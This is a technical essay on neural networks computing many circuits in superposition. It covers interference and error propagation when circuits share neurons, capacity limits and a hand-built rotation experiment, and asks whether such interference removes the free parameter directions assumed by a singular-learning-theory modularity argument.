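| Source | Hänni and colleagues | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
| Functions computed | m(m − 1)/2 | m per layer | m′ |
| Width, up to logarithmic factors | m^(2/3) | m^(2/3)·s² | √m′ |
| Active features | At most s | At most s | At most 2 in the basic result |
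| Result | Within ε | Within ε, with noise reduced after each layer | Exact |

If the list contains every pair, √m′ is about 0.7m, so Adler and Shavit's construction needs more neurons than there are features, while Hänni and colleagues' needs only about m^(2/3). The all-pairs layer can be smaller because it uses the same random weights for every possible list. The readouts, which do not count as part of the layer, select the wanted ANDs. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to make the selection, and they prove that this takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters.

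With many layers, the comparison reverses. Hänni and colleagues' construction handles about D^1.5 functions per layer, and Adler and Shavit's handles nearly D². Borobia and colleagues argue that the results are compatible because their accuracy requirements differ. Hänni and colleagues keep every linear reading accurate to about 1/√D, whereas Adler and Shavit only need the interference to stay on the right side of a threshold. The D^1.5 limit therefore applies to Hänni and colleagues' construction, not to superposition in general.

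This affects capacity through the length of the codes. If each feature's code has k neurons, the noise on each neuron is roughly √(mk)/D. Hänni and colleagues use codes of about √D neurons, which limits m to D^1.5. Adler and Shavit use codes of about log m′ neurons, so m can grow almost as fast as D². But when two active features share a neuron, the reading of each can shift by 1/k, which is 0.01 for a code of 100 neurons and 0.1 for a code of 10. An error of 0.1 is too large if the readings must be accurate, but a threshold removes it.

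Borobia and colleagues measured the same effect in random codes with 65,536 features in 256 dimensions. With two features on, the linear readings had a typical error of 0.088, but thresholding them at 1/2 still identified exactly which features were on in at least 95% of trials.

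## How does interference build up when whole circuits share neurons?

The constructions described so far compute logic gates, whose values are 0 or 1. A circuit in a trained network may work with continuous values and need several layers, so its errors at one layer become part of its input at the next. In their June 2025 framework, Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate how much noise such circuits cause one another when one large network runs them all.

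The framework corrects one that Bushnaq and Mendel developed at Apollo Research in 2024. The earlier version placed each small network's activations in a random subspace of the large network and copied each of the small network's neurons onto several shared ones. Linsefors got the same noise estimate for one layer, but found that the noise grows too much from layer to layer. The 2025 version arranges the circuits differently. Both versions conclude that the number of circuits that fit depends on how many parameters they have in total, not on how many neurons.

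### Writing small networks into a large one

The large network, or host, has D neurons in each layer. There are T circuits, each with d neurons per layer and as many layers as the host. Together the circuits have more neurons than the host (Td > D), but at most z of them are active on any one input. All the neurons of an inactive circuit should be at zero.

Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each host layer into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on, so neurons of the same circuit never share a host neuron. Each circuit neuron has copies on S host neurons in its block. Any two circuits share at most one host neuron per block. The allocation changes at every layer so that a circuit does not keep sharing neurons with the same other circuits.

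In an experiment described below, the host has D = 1,000 neurons per layer and each circuit has d = 4, so each layer divides into four blocks of 250. Without sharing, 250 circuits would fit. With S = 6, each circuit occupies 24 host neurons per layer, and Linsefors and Bushnaq fit in 557 circuits. Each host neuron is part of about 13 circuits, and each circuit has about 74 neighbours with which it shares a neuron in every block.

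The rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per block limits T. Each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in a block, and no other circuit can use those pairs. For 250 neurons and S = 6, this allows at most 2,075 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq choose the neurons with a method based on prime numbers, which produces at most 557.

Let E_t be the D × d matrix that copies circuit t's neurons onto the host, with a 1 for each copy and 0 elsewhere. Let U_t be the d × D matrix that averages the S copies of each neuron to read the circuit's activations back. If w_t is the circuit's own weight matrix, the host's weights at layer l are

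W^l = Σ_t E_t^l w_t^l U_t^(l−1)

Each term, read from right to left, extracts a circuit's activations from the previous layer, applies the circuit's weights and copies the result onto that circuit's neurons in the next layer. The host applies the whole sum to every input, including the terms for inactive circuits.

The inputs to the first layer can arrive already arranged for the first step of each circuit, so the host does not have to read anything out of shared neurons there. The largest error appears only from layer 2 onwards, and Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that toy models with one computing layer miss it.

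### Overlap error

Suppose that circuit u is active and writes a value v onto its S copies of some neuron. If circuit t is inactive and shares one of those host neurons, one of the S values that it averages is v when it should be 0, so it reads v/S. Each of t's S neurons has a chance of about Sd/D of also belonging to u, so the two circuits share a neuron with a probability of about S²d/D. The mean squared error that u causes in t is therefore

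(S²d/D) · (v/S)² = (d/D) · v²

If z circuits are active and their values are unrelated, their contributions to the mean squared overlap error add up. The typical error is √(zd/D) relative to the size of the activations.

The number of copies, S, cancels out because extra copies make each leak smaller but more likely. S still matters in the worst case, where a circuit is a neighbour of all z active circuits and can have an error of z/S.

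*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer of threshold units that read features from a shared vector. It finds interference of order √(k/D) when k features are active in D dimensions. This agrees with the overlap error, since z active circuits have zd active neurons in total.

### Propagation error

For one active circuit in the 1,000-neuron host, the overlap error is only about 0.06. But it affects every inactive circuit, and they pass it on.

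An inactive circuit should read zero but instead reads an error with a mean square of about zd/D. The host multiplies this error by the circuit's weights and writes the result onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer. An active circuit then picks up a fraction d/D of the mean square, on average, from each inactive circuit. There are nearly T inactive circuits, so the total is

T · (d/D) · (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

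Linsefors and Bushnaq call this the propagation error. It depends on the total number of circuits T, not just the number of active ones, because switching a circuit off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in place.

An active circuit also carries its existing error forward, and each layer adds a new contribution of about the same size. The typical error at layer l is therefore √((l−1)zTd²/D²). The leading terms are as follows:

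| Layer | Mean squared error, inactive circuits | Mean squared error, active circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zd/D | (z − 1)d/D |
| 2 | zd/D | zTd²/D² |
| l | zd/D | (l − 1)zTd²/D² |

If all constants are 1 and one of 557 circuits is active, the typical error on that circuit is about 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.19 at layer 5. Noise can also wrongly switch one of an active circuit's ReLUs on or off, but Linsefors and Bushnaq show that their estimates already include this effect.

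### Why each circuit must use few neurons

The figures in the table are for the case where almost no noise passes from one inactive circuit to another. If noise passed freely, each layer would multiply the mean squared error by about Td/D, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the host. For the 557 circuits the factor is 2.2, so the mean squared error would grow about 3,000-fold in ten layers.

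The flat part of the ReLU stops noise from passing through inactive neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq require that small disturbances to an inactive circuit's activations leave its output at exactly zero. For example, a neuron with a bias of −0.5 outputs zero as long as the noise on its input stays below 0.5. A host neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays off, so noise can get through only where an active circuit has switched a neuron on.

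The neurons used by an active circuit have to let its signal through, so they let noise through too. In the 1,000-neuron host, one active circuit switches on at most 24 neurons, or 2.4%. If each circuit used half of the host's neurons, a single active circuit could let noise through half of the layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively expect each circuit to use a small share of the neurons in any network that computes in superposition over several layers, though they have not investigated whether operations such as layer normalisation could reduce noise in another way.

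Linsefors and Bushnaq note that about 20% of the neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward layers are active at a time, far more than in their construction. But a network could block noise with neurons that are on as well as with neurons that are off, because two ReLUs can combine into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat both below 0 and above 1.

Evidence from training is limited. In preliminary experiments with one-layer networks, Linsefors found that circuits did not connect sparsely to neurons until she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. Shi and colleagues describe a trained one-layer network in which each feature uses only 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. A single layer has no propagation error to suppress, so something else probably caused the sparse connections in Shi's network.

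The error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues remove errors from active features too, but they make the network deeper and work only for discrete values. The flat ReLU needs no extra layers and allows continuous values, but it removes errors only from inactive circuits, so errors in active circuits accumulate. Trained models may have their own correction mechanisms. Borobia and colleagues cite Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found evidence of feature-specific error correction when they perturbed large language models.

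### How many circuits fit

For the typical error to stay small, zTd²/D² must be well below 1. It is harder to make every active circuit work on every input, because then the largest error has to be small. The largest of n random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. Here n is roughly the number of ways to choose z active circuits out of T, and its logarithm is about z log T. The squared error therefore gains a factor of about z log T, and the number of circuits that fit is

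T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors

Without superposition, the limit would be D/d. If the host only has to store the circuits' activations for a later readout, Linsefors and Bushnaq put the limit at about (1/d)·e^(D/(8zd)). For circuits of width 10 with five active at a time, the formulas give these values when all constants and logarithms are set to 1:

| Host width D | Circuits without sharing | Circuits with sharing | Circuits whose activations fit in storage |
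|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 7 billion |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 160,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

At these widths, including the factor log T reduces the 40,000 circuits to about 4,700. The formula also leaves out depth. The mean squared error is proportional to l − 1, so T has to fall roughly in proportion to the number of layers to keep the final error the same.

In the formula, D²/d² is the number of circuits that would together have as many weights as the host, since T circuits have Td² weights per layer and the host has D². No construction could fit far more circuits than this, because the host's parameters have to contain enough information to specify every circuit. Bushnaq and Mendel had already concluded from this limit that parameter space, unlike activation space, has no superposition.

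The worst-case estimate treats errors on different inputs as independent, which Linsefors and Bushnaq say is not entirely true. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of dependence exactly for one layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features, k of which are active. They set each AND's threshold at 1.5, halfway between the readings for one active feature and for two. When k is very small compared with m, the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero only if the width is above about 16k log m. But a width of 8k log m is enough to make it nearly certain that all outputs are correct.

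The two requirements differ because the ANDs share features. In rare cases, a few badly read features spoil many ANDs at once, which raises the expected number of errors without making failures common. If the errors were independent, both requirements would need the larger width. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume independence, which may similarly overstate the width that circuits need, though such a constant factor would not change how capacity grows with D.

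### A test with rotations

In December 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the framework in *Rotations in superposition* by setting all the weights of a host network by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed, randomly chosen angle at each layer. The circuits have six layers, including the input, so they perform five rotations.

A plain rotation does not tolerate noise, because it turns a small stray vector into another of the same size. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. If r is a component of the rotated vector, the circuit outputs

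ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

The vectors have length 1 at most, so r lies between −1 and 1. When α = 1, the output is ReLU(r + 1) − 1 = r, and when α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1) = 0. The circuit passes α itself to the next layer through a step made of two neurons:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This is 0 when α is below 0.25 and 1 when α is above 0.75, so it removes any error of up to 0.25. (One of the published equations has the two terms in reverse order.) Two neurons for the step and two for the vector give d = 4.

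The framework originally assumed, among other things, that different circuits have unrelated weights. The rotations violated this assumption because every circuit computes its on-indicator in the same way. When circuits have similar weights, their leaks can add up in one direction instead of partly cancelling. Linsefors and Bushnaq solved this by embedding the circuits' average weights separately, with small negative weights between unconnected neurons so that the average leak is zero.

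They then ran the 557 circuits in the 1,000-neuron host with one, two or three active at a time. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The table shows how many rotations the circuits completed before reaching that point:

| Active circuits z | Average over circuits | Worst circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The theory predicted the errors well only while they were small. For one active circuit, a refined formula in *Rotations in superposition* gives a mean squared error of (l − 1)T(d/D − 1/(ST))², which is about 0.03 at the fifth rotation. The measured value was at least 1, more than 30 times the prediction.

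Linsefors and Bushnaq attribute the difference to what they call a "seizure". Once noise exceeds the tolerance of some inactive circuits, it switches on neurons that should be off. These let through more noise, which switches on more neurons. They think the seizure starts with the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

This may be because the shifts from active neighbours add up. One active neighbour raises an inactive circuit's on-indicator by 1/6, or about 0.17, and the step removes this shift. Two active neighbours on different host neurons raise it by 0.33, which is above the limit of 0.25. Any two circuits have about ten neighbours in common, so when two are active, some inactive circuits are partly on from the start. To keep the shift from three active neighbours below 0.25, S would have to be at least 13, and the limit on shared pairs would then allow at most 399 circuits in this host.

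In this task, the host could avoid the problem by copying the on-indicators from the input through every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq chose not to do this because they wanted a general method, and in a real network the earlier layers probably help determine which circuits the later layers use. Error-correcting layers could clean up the on-indicators but not the rotated vectors, unless the circuits allowed only a discrete set of angles.

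### How wide the host has to be

The failures occurred with only about 2D/d circuits, twice as many as would fit without sharing. In a reply to a reader, Linsefors says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. She does not say how many active circuits this assumes. The predictions got worse as more circuits were active, so the limit is probably lower when several are active.

At D = 1,000 and d = 4, the threshold allows 250 circuits, which is exactly the number that fits without any sharing. The 557 circuits in the experiment had a value of 0.0089, more than twice the threshold. If the same threshold applies to wider hosts, the benefit of sharing grows with width:

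| Host width D | Circuits without sharing | Circuits allowed by the threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 2,500,000 | 100 |

This extrapolation may be optimistic. If T log T must stay proportional to D²/d², as in the worst-case estimate, the limit at D = 10,000 is about 14,000 circuits, six times the number without sharing. Linsefors acknowledges that the networks she can run on her laptop leave little room for superposition in the regime where the framework works. The experiment therefore supports the error formulas at small noise levels, but does not yet support the claim that many more circuits than D/d can run reliably.

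Linsefors and Bushnaq conclude that independent circuits take up a lot of a network's capacity, which makes it puzzling that language models can memorise so many facts. They suggest that the circuits for recalling facts may be shallow, which would give errors fewer layers to build up in, and that many may not be independent. For example, a model could use the same neurons to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is", since both answers are Paris. Real models may also contain fewer circuits than the theory allows, and Bushnaq's early results for GPT-2 suggest that they do.

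### Avoiding noise when one circuit is active

Another construction, which Gibson proposed in 2025, has no error, but only one circuit can be active at a time. It divides the host layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks (i, j). This fits D²/d² circuits, one for each pair, with no logarithmic factor.

The input consists of the circuit's input vector and a code for the pair (i, j). The computation has three steps:

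1. The host loads the vector into block i.
2. The code for j puts a large negative bias on every block except j in the next layer, so only block j can be active. The weights from block i to block j are the circuit's own, so block j now contains the output of the circuit's first layer.
3. The host repeats the step in the opposite direction, from j to i, with the weights of the circuit's second layer. The vector continues to move between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

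In this arrangement many circuits share each neuron, but each circuit has its own d × d weights at every layer. The codes require about D/d + log₂(D/d) extra neurons, and loading and unloading the vector requires two extra layers. For D = 1,024 and d = 8, a host 1,159 neurons wide could run any one of 16,384 circuits, compared with 144 without sharing. Gibson tested one layer of an earlier version, with 16,384 random circuits and a width of 1,280. One layer is enough to check the method because each layer's output has the same format as its input.

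Gibson aims for zero error because neural networks can greatly amplify small disturbances, so estimates that ignore constant factors may be of little use for networks of realistic size. But the method does not extend directly to several circuits active at once. Suppose the circuits (i, j) and (k, m), which use four different blocks, are both active. The code for m then shuts off block j, and the code for j shuts off block m, so neither circuit produces an output. Even if both blocks could stay open, block j would receive the vector from block k as well as the one from block i. The weights from k to j belong to a third circuit, (k, j), which should be inactive, so its signal would mix with the signal of (i, j).

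## Does interference remove the free directions?

Sharing neurons could reduce a network's freedom by using up the free directions inside each circuit and by letting a change that is harmless to one circuit disturb the others. If both effects were complete, the circuits would fill every direction in every layer, each circuit would overlap with nearly all the others, and any change in the parameters would alter some output. Sharing neurons would then remove all the extra freedom that the modularity argument attributes to separate modules.

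This is the "tension between SLT [singular learning theory] and superposition" that the reader of Apollo Research's summary saw. In its paper, Apollo Research speculates that its method for finding modules failed on language models because it assumed there were no more features than dimensions.

### Dependent activations

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures inside a network that create free directions, though they do not expect these to account for all the degeneracy in real networks. Packing affects each structure differently.

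The simplest is a linear dependence between the activations f₁, …, f_D in a layer. Suppose that some fixed weighted sum of them is zero on every training input x:

c₁f₁(x) + … + c_D f_D(x) = 0

Each neuron in the next layer receives its own weighted sum of the same activations, so adding any multiple of c₁, …, c_D to its weights has no effect. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, a neuron that receives both with weights of 2 could equally use weights of 3 and 1. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, one dependence frees 1,000 parameters, one for each neuron. These free directions do not interact, so each counts as a full free parameter.

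At a finite loss scale, the dependence does not have to be exact. If the root mean square of the activations along some direction is below √ε, a weight that reads this direction can change by a whole unit without raising the loss by more than about ε. (This assumes that the change reaches the output at full strength.)

Packing features into superposition leaves few such directions. Suppose m features have random directions in D dimensions, and each is active with strength 1 on a fraction p of inputs. The mean square activation along a typical direction is then about mp/D. For D = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this is below ε only if fewer than 0.1 features are active on average. A layer that averages even one active feature per input therefore has almost no unused directions at this scale.

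However, a layer with one independent feature for each of its D dimensions already has no freedom of this kind, so packing in more features cannot remove any. Packing reduces this freedom only in comparison with a network that leaves some of its dimensions unused.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how fully language models use their activation spaces. Their measure, the effective rank, equals the full width of a layer if the activations spread evenly over all its directions. It was only about 60% of the width for the outputs of attention layers, compared with about 90% for the outputs of feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the spread was more than 1% of the largest spread along every direction of the residual stream, but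 along only 74.7% of directions in the attention outputs.

The residual stream therefore has few nearly unused directions. Attention outputs have more, but later layers read them only as part of the residual stream, so these extra directions do not by themselves free any weights in those layers. These figures also don't show that superposition used up the directions, since a layer with one feature per dimension would have a high effective rank too.

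### Dependent gradients

In the second structure, a small change in some combination of the next layer's inputs does not affect the network's output for any training input. The weights that feed this combination can then change slightly without changing those outputs, which gives as many candidate free directions as the current layer has neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these directions may not be fully free, because the loss is flat only to second order. For example, if moving a weight by δ changes the output by δ², the loss rises by δ⁴. At ε = 0.0001 the weight can move by at most 0.1, ten times as far as an ordinary weight. This weight counts as half a parameter, as with the quartic loss described earlier.

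Packing tends to remove these directions too, because each circuit that reads from a layer makes the output sensitive to more combinations of that layer's neurons. The hand-built host described earlier has 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 rotation circuits. Each circuit takes four readings, each the average of six neurons. Even with only one circuit active, a disturbance of length 1 in a random direction causes a total squared error of about 0.0007 in that circuit's readings, seven times ε.

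### Synchronised neurons

Two ReLU neurons are synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. A ReLU neuron that is on passes its input through unchanged, so a group of synchronised neurons acts as a linear map whenever it is on. We can then mix the neurons' incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as the mixing does not change when any of them is on.

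According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a group of s synchronised neurons has up to s² freedoms of this kind, including the s rescalings that ReLU neurons always allow. Four neurons that fire together have up to 16 freedoms, while four that fire on different inputs have 4. Some of the 16 may coincide with freedoms from dependent activations, so adding the two counts can overstate the total.

Neurons that serve different circuits usually stop firing together, but this depends on how neurons are assigned to circuits. In a rotation circuit, all four neurons are on when the circuit is active and off when it is not. If 250 rotation circuits each have their own four neurons, a layer of 1,000 neurons has up to 250 × 16 = 4,000 freedoms.

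With 557 circuits in the same layer, each neuron serves about 13 circuits and is on when any of them is active. But the host's designers gave each circuit the same positions in all four blocks of neurons. The four neurons at a given position therefore serve the same circuits and still fire together as long as noise does not switch any of the neurons on, so the layer keeps its 4,000 free directions.

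If the designers had chosen the positions separately for each block, two neurons of one circuit would usually have only that circuit in common. Of the 25 circuits that switch on at least one of them, only one would switch on both, so with one circuit active at a time, the two neurons would behave differently on 24 of 557 inputs. For activations of size 1, this gives a mean squared difference of about 0.04, or 400 times ε, which is too large for the neurons to count as approximately synchronised. The layer's only free directions would be its 1,000 rescalings. Circuits that training packs irregularly would probably also lose most of the freedom that comes from synchronised neurons.

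Networks may have few exactly free directions for interference to remove. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) looked for ways to change the parameters of a randomly initialised network without changing its function, beyond reordering and rescaling its neurons. Their experiments suggest that such changes become rarer as networks get wider and more common as they get deeper. Theory offers little guidance for trained networks with several hidden layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner and Grillo, 2026) describes the sets of parameters that give the same function as largely uncharacterised for networks with more than one hidden layer.

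### A thousand harmless couplings

According to the coupling formula, a single coupling no stronger than √ε removes no free directions, but many such couplings can add up, as in the earlier example with 100 of them. When circuits share neurons, almost every circuit may have a weak coupling to almost every other.

For example, let ε = 0.0001 again, and suppose that a receiver activation has couplings of 0.01 to 1,000 sender activations in other circuits. A unit change in one sender produces a squared error of 0.01² = 0.0001, which is just within the loss scale. But independent unit changes in all 1,000 senders, with random signs, produce an average squared error of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, which is 1,000 times ε.

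Even so, the receiver may impose far fewer than 1,000 constraints, because it depends only on the weighted sum of the senders. If each sender's shift is the same on every input, the receiver stays within the loss scale whenever the shifts sum to between −1 and 1. If each shift can take any value from −1 to 1, about 4.4% of all combinations satisfy this single constraint. This loses 4.5 bits, less than the 6.6 bits lost to one coupling of strength 1.

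More receivers add more constraints. Suppose 1,000 receivers each have couplings of 0.01, with random signs, to the same 1,000 senders. A combined change of length 1, spread over the senders, then causes a total squared error of about 0.1, the same as a single coupling of about 0.3 would cause. According to the formula, a coupling of that size counts about three quarters as much as one of full strength. The small couplings could therefore remove several hundred degrees of freedom together, although each counts as zero on its own.

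The host with 557 circuits has the same problem. Each inactive circuit passes a little noise to the active one, the propagation error described earlier. One inactive circuit contributes a mean squared error of about 0.000016, well below ε, but together they contribute about 0.009, or 90 times ε. Weak connections also add up in the trained one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by 0.1 nats.

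### Can sparse activity restore the freedom?

A defender of the modularity argument can reply that most features are inactive on most inputs. If each sender is active on a fraction p of inputs, and its change matters only then, the average squared error at one receiver is 0.1p. This is below ε if p is less than 0.001, or when fewer than one of the 1,000 senders is active at a time on average. At p = 0.001, the direction of the changes also matters little, because the average squared error only doubles if they all push the same way.

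But moderately sparse activity can leave less freedom than constant activity. When every sender is always active, shifts that cancel on one input cancel on all of them. But if different inputs activate different senders, each input constrains a different sum of shifts, so one receiver can constrain nearly every sender separately. The table shows the effect for one receiver with 1,000 couplings of 0.01. The last column is calculated from the fraction of combinations of shifts, each between −1 and 1, that keep the average squared error within ε.

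| Fraction of inputs on which each sender is active | Average number of active senders | Average squared error from unit changes | Freedom lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 ε | 4.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 ε | About 2,200 bits |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 ε | About 600 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 | ε | Almost none |

At p = 0.1, the 1,000 couplings have the same effect as about 330 independent couplings of strength 1. Sparse activity therefore restores the freedom only when very few interfering features are active together, and a tenfold increase in activity from that level can remove much of it again.

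Real couplings can also be stronger than 0.01. In the rotation host, an inactive circuit receives one sixth of an active neighbour's activation. With one circuit active at a time, the mean squared error in an inactive circuit is about 4/1,000 = 0.004, or 40 times ε. The host would need more than 40,000 neurons per layer for sparse activity alone to bring the error below ε.

Sparse activity also makes interference small but not zero, so the directions it frees stop being free at a small enough loss scale. According to the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, even small approximation errors can invalidate singular learning theory's predictions for infinite data.

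### Can noise tolerance restore it?

A threshold in a circuit can block small disturbances completely. For example, the on-indicator in a rotation circuit passes through a step that outputs exactly 0 for any input below 0.25. If an inactive circuit receives 1,000 couplings of 0.01 through such a step, up to 25 senders can each change by a whole unit in the same direction without any effect. As long as no training input pushes the total interference above the 0.25 margin, the loss is exactly flat and these directions remain free at every loss scale.

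The margin limits how far each parameter can move, and it protects active circuits much less than inactive ones because active circuits pass on errors along with their signals. Noise tolerance therefore makes parameter changes free when they affect only inactive circuits. When two circuits are active, each still receives a mean squared error of about 0.004 from the other.

Noise tolerance does not stop all the noise from inactive circuits either, since the propagation error of 90 times ε was calculated assuming that they have it. The error would be about this large if every circuit moved along its own free direction far enough to change its weights completely. Keeping it within ε would require moves about a tenth as large. In any host where T circuits of width d share D neurons, this error is larger than d/D, because Td is larger than D. With d = 4 and ε = 0.0001, it can fall below ε only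 if the host is wider than 40,000 neurons, the same width that sparse activity alone requires.

Language models do tolerate small changes to their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Small changes had little effect on the output within a region, but could change it a lot at the boundary between two regions. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switched sign. The tolerance therefore seems to involve more than neurons that stay off.

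*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports related behaviour in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. The models' layers compressed the space around activations from real text relative to more distant regions, and stretched the space between activations from different texts. Artificial activations behaved more like natural ones as they passed through the layers. But compression shrinks a disturbance without removing it, so it does not make the loss exactly flat the way an ideal threshold would.

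The modularity argument also depends on the tolerance applying specifically to interference. A network should respond to a change in one feature but not to a disturbance of the same size spread over many. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They disturbed activations in an early layer along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two such directions. They then measured how large each disturbance had to be to change a late layer by a set amount.

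They summarised the results with an exponent, here called q. If q = 2 and the directions are scaled to equal sensitivity, a disturbance's effect depends only on its size, so no set of directions is special. If q is larger than 2, a disturbance that mixes concepts has to be larger than one along a single concept to have the same effect. They found that q was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones, as feature-specific error correction predicts.

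But the effect is modest. In their model, a disturbance spread equally over k features must be k^(1/2 − 1/q) times as large as one along a single feature to have the same effect. At q = 2.3, this factor is 1.05 for two features and, if the formula extends that far, about 1.6 for 1,000. If a network responded only to the largest component, the factor for 1,000 features would be about 32. All three studies disturbed activations, not weights. A change in the weights can affect many inputs and layers at once, so these results are evidence that a margin exists but do not show how many parameters are free.

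### What is left of the modularity argument

Interference removes some free directions and leaves others, depending on which circuits are active together and on the loss scale. The four assumptions behind the modularity argument fare differently:

| Assumption | With shared neurons | When it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation direction belongs to one module | Fails, because each neuron serves several circuits | Only if the circuits are few enough to keep separate directions |
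| There are few mediating variables | Fails over the whole training set | Approximately, on a single input, if few circuits are active and the rest ignore noise |
| Couplings below √ε are harmless | Fails when many of them act together | If about one interfering feature is active at a time, or if the total disturbance stays within the receiver's margin |
| Constraints are independent, so their costs add | Fails when the same variables are always active, which leaves more freedom than the sum suggests | More nearly, if different variables are active on different inputs |

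The failure of the first assumption most weakens the argument as Bushnaq and colleagues wrote it, because they assign parameters to modules based on how the activations are divided. Repairing the argument would require a way to divide the parameters that does not depend on dividing the neurons.

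## Can circuits that share neurons still be separate in parameter space?

A module does not have to be a set of neurons. In the host with 557 rotation circuits, each layer's weight matrix is a sum of 557 matrices, one per circuit. The host's parameter vector θ, which lists all its weights, is therefore also a sum of one vector per circuit:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T

These vectors overlap much less than the circuits' neurons do. A circuit occupies 24 neurons in each layer, so it uses at most 24 × 24 = 576 of the million weights between two layers. The average neuron serves about 13 circuits, but the average weight serves at most 0.32. Two circuits share a weight only if they share neurons in two consecutive layers, which is rare because the allocation changes from layer to layer. (These figures leave out the small correction for the circuits' average weights, which affects the whole matrix.)

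A defender of the modularity argument can therefore define a module as a set of directions in parameter space. The argument would then work only if trained networks have such modules and the free directions in different modules don't interact.

### No superposition in parameter space

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) conclude from their construction that "there is no superposition in parameter space". They mean that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, but cannot perform more independent operations than it has parameters.

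Their reason is the information limit described earlier, that the host's parameters must contain enough bits to specify every circuit. A rotation circuit has at most 16 weights per layer, so a layer with a million weights has room for at most about 62,500 such circuits. The 557 circuits need at most 8,912 weights per layer, less than 1% of the host's.

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons because only a few features are active on any one input. But the weights are the same for every input, so all the circuit vectors are present in the sum. If there are more vectors than parameters, many different sets of circuits add up to the same θ, and nothing in the weights distinguishes them.

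The information argument limits the number of bits, not the number of circuits. If each weight has 16 bits of precision and a circuit needs only four bits, circuits could in principle outnumber weights. Similar circuits also need fewer bits together than separately. The limit of one operation per parameter is therefore approximate, and it applies to operations that have little in common.

### Many models in one set of weights

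Cheung and others (2019), in *Superposition of Many Models into One*, seem to provide a counterexample. They stored many models in a single set of weights and could retrieve each one. In one version of their method, model k has a key C_k, a diagonal matrix of random +1s and −1s. The stored matrix is the sum of the products W_k C_k. To run model k on an input x, one first multiplies x by the same key. Since C_k C_k is the identity, the result is

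W_k x + Σ_{j≠k} W_j C_j C_k x

The first term is the correct output. In the other terms, the mismatched keys scramble the signs of the input, so the other models add something like random noise.

This noise is small only if each model leaves much of its weight matrix unused. Suppose each model responds equally to r of the D input dimensions and ignores the rest, and its own inputs lie in those r dimensions. Little of a scrambled input lies in the dimensions that another model responds to, so each of the other models adds noise of relative size √(r/D). With D = 1,000, r = 10 and ten other models, the total noise is about 0.32. If the models used all 1,000 dimensions, it would be about 3.2, and the output would be useless.

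The method therefore stays within the parameter limit. Eleven models of this kind contain about 220,000 independent numbers, which fit easily into a million weights. The method also has an easier task than the host, because the user supplies the key and only one model runs at a time. A network that runs several circuits at once has to determine which ones to use without being given a key.

### Directions that are free on some inputs

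Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space implements this mechanism, even though the mechanism may involve neurons in several layers. When the network uses this fact, changing the parameters along the vector changes the output. Removing the vector should make no difference on all other inputs.

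This freedom is degeneracy that depends on the input. It can arise because the weights respond to a direction in which the current activations are zero, or because they feed a neuron that stays off. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) connect it to singular learning theory in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They reason that if a network is degenerate over its whole training set, it probably has further free directions on any subset of the data.

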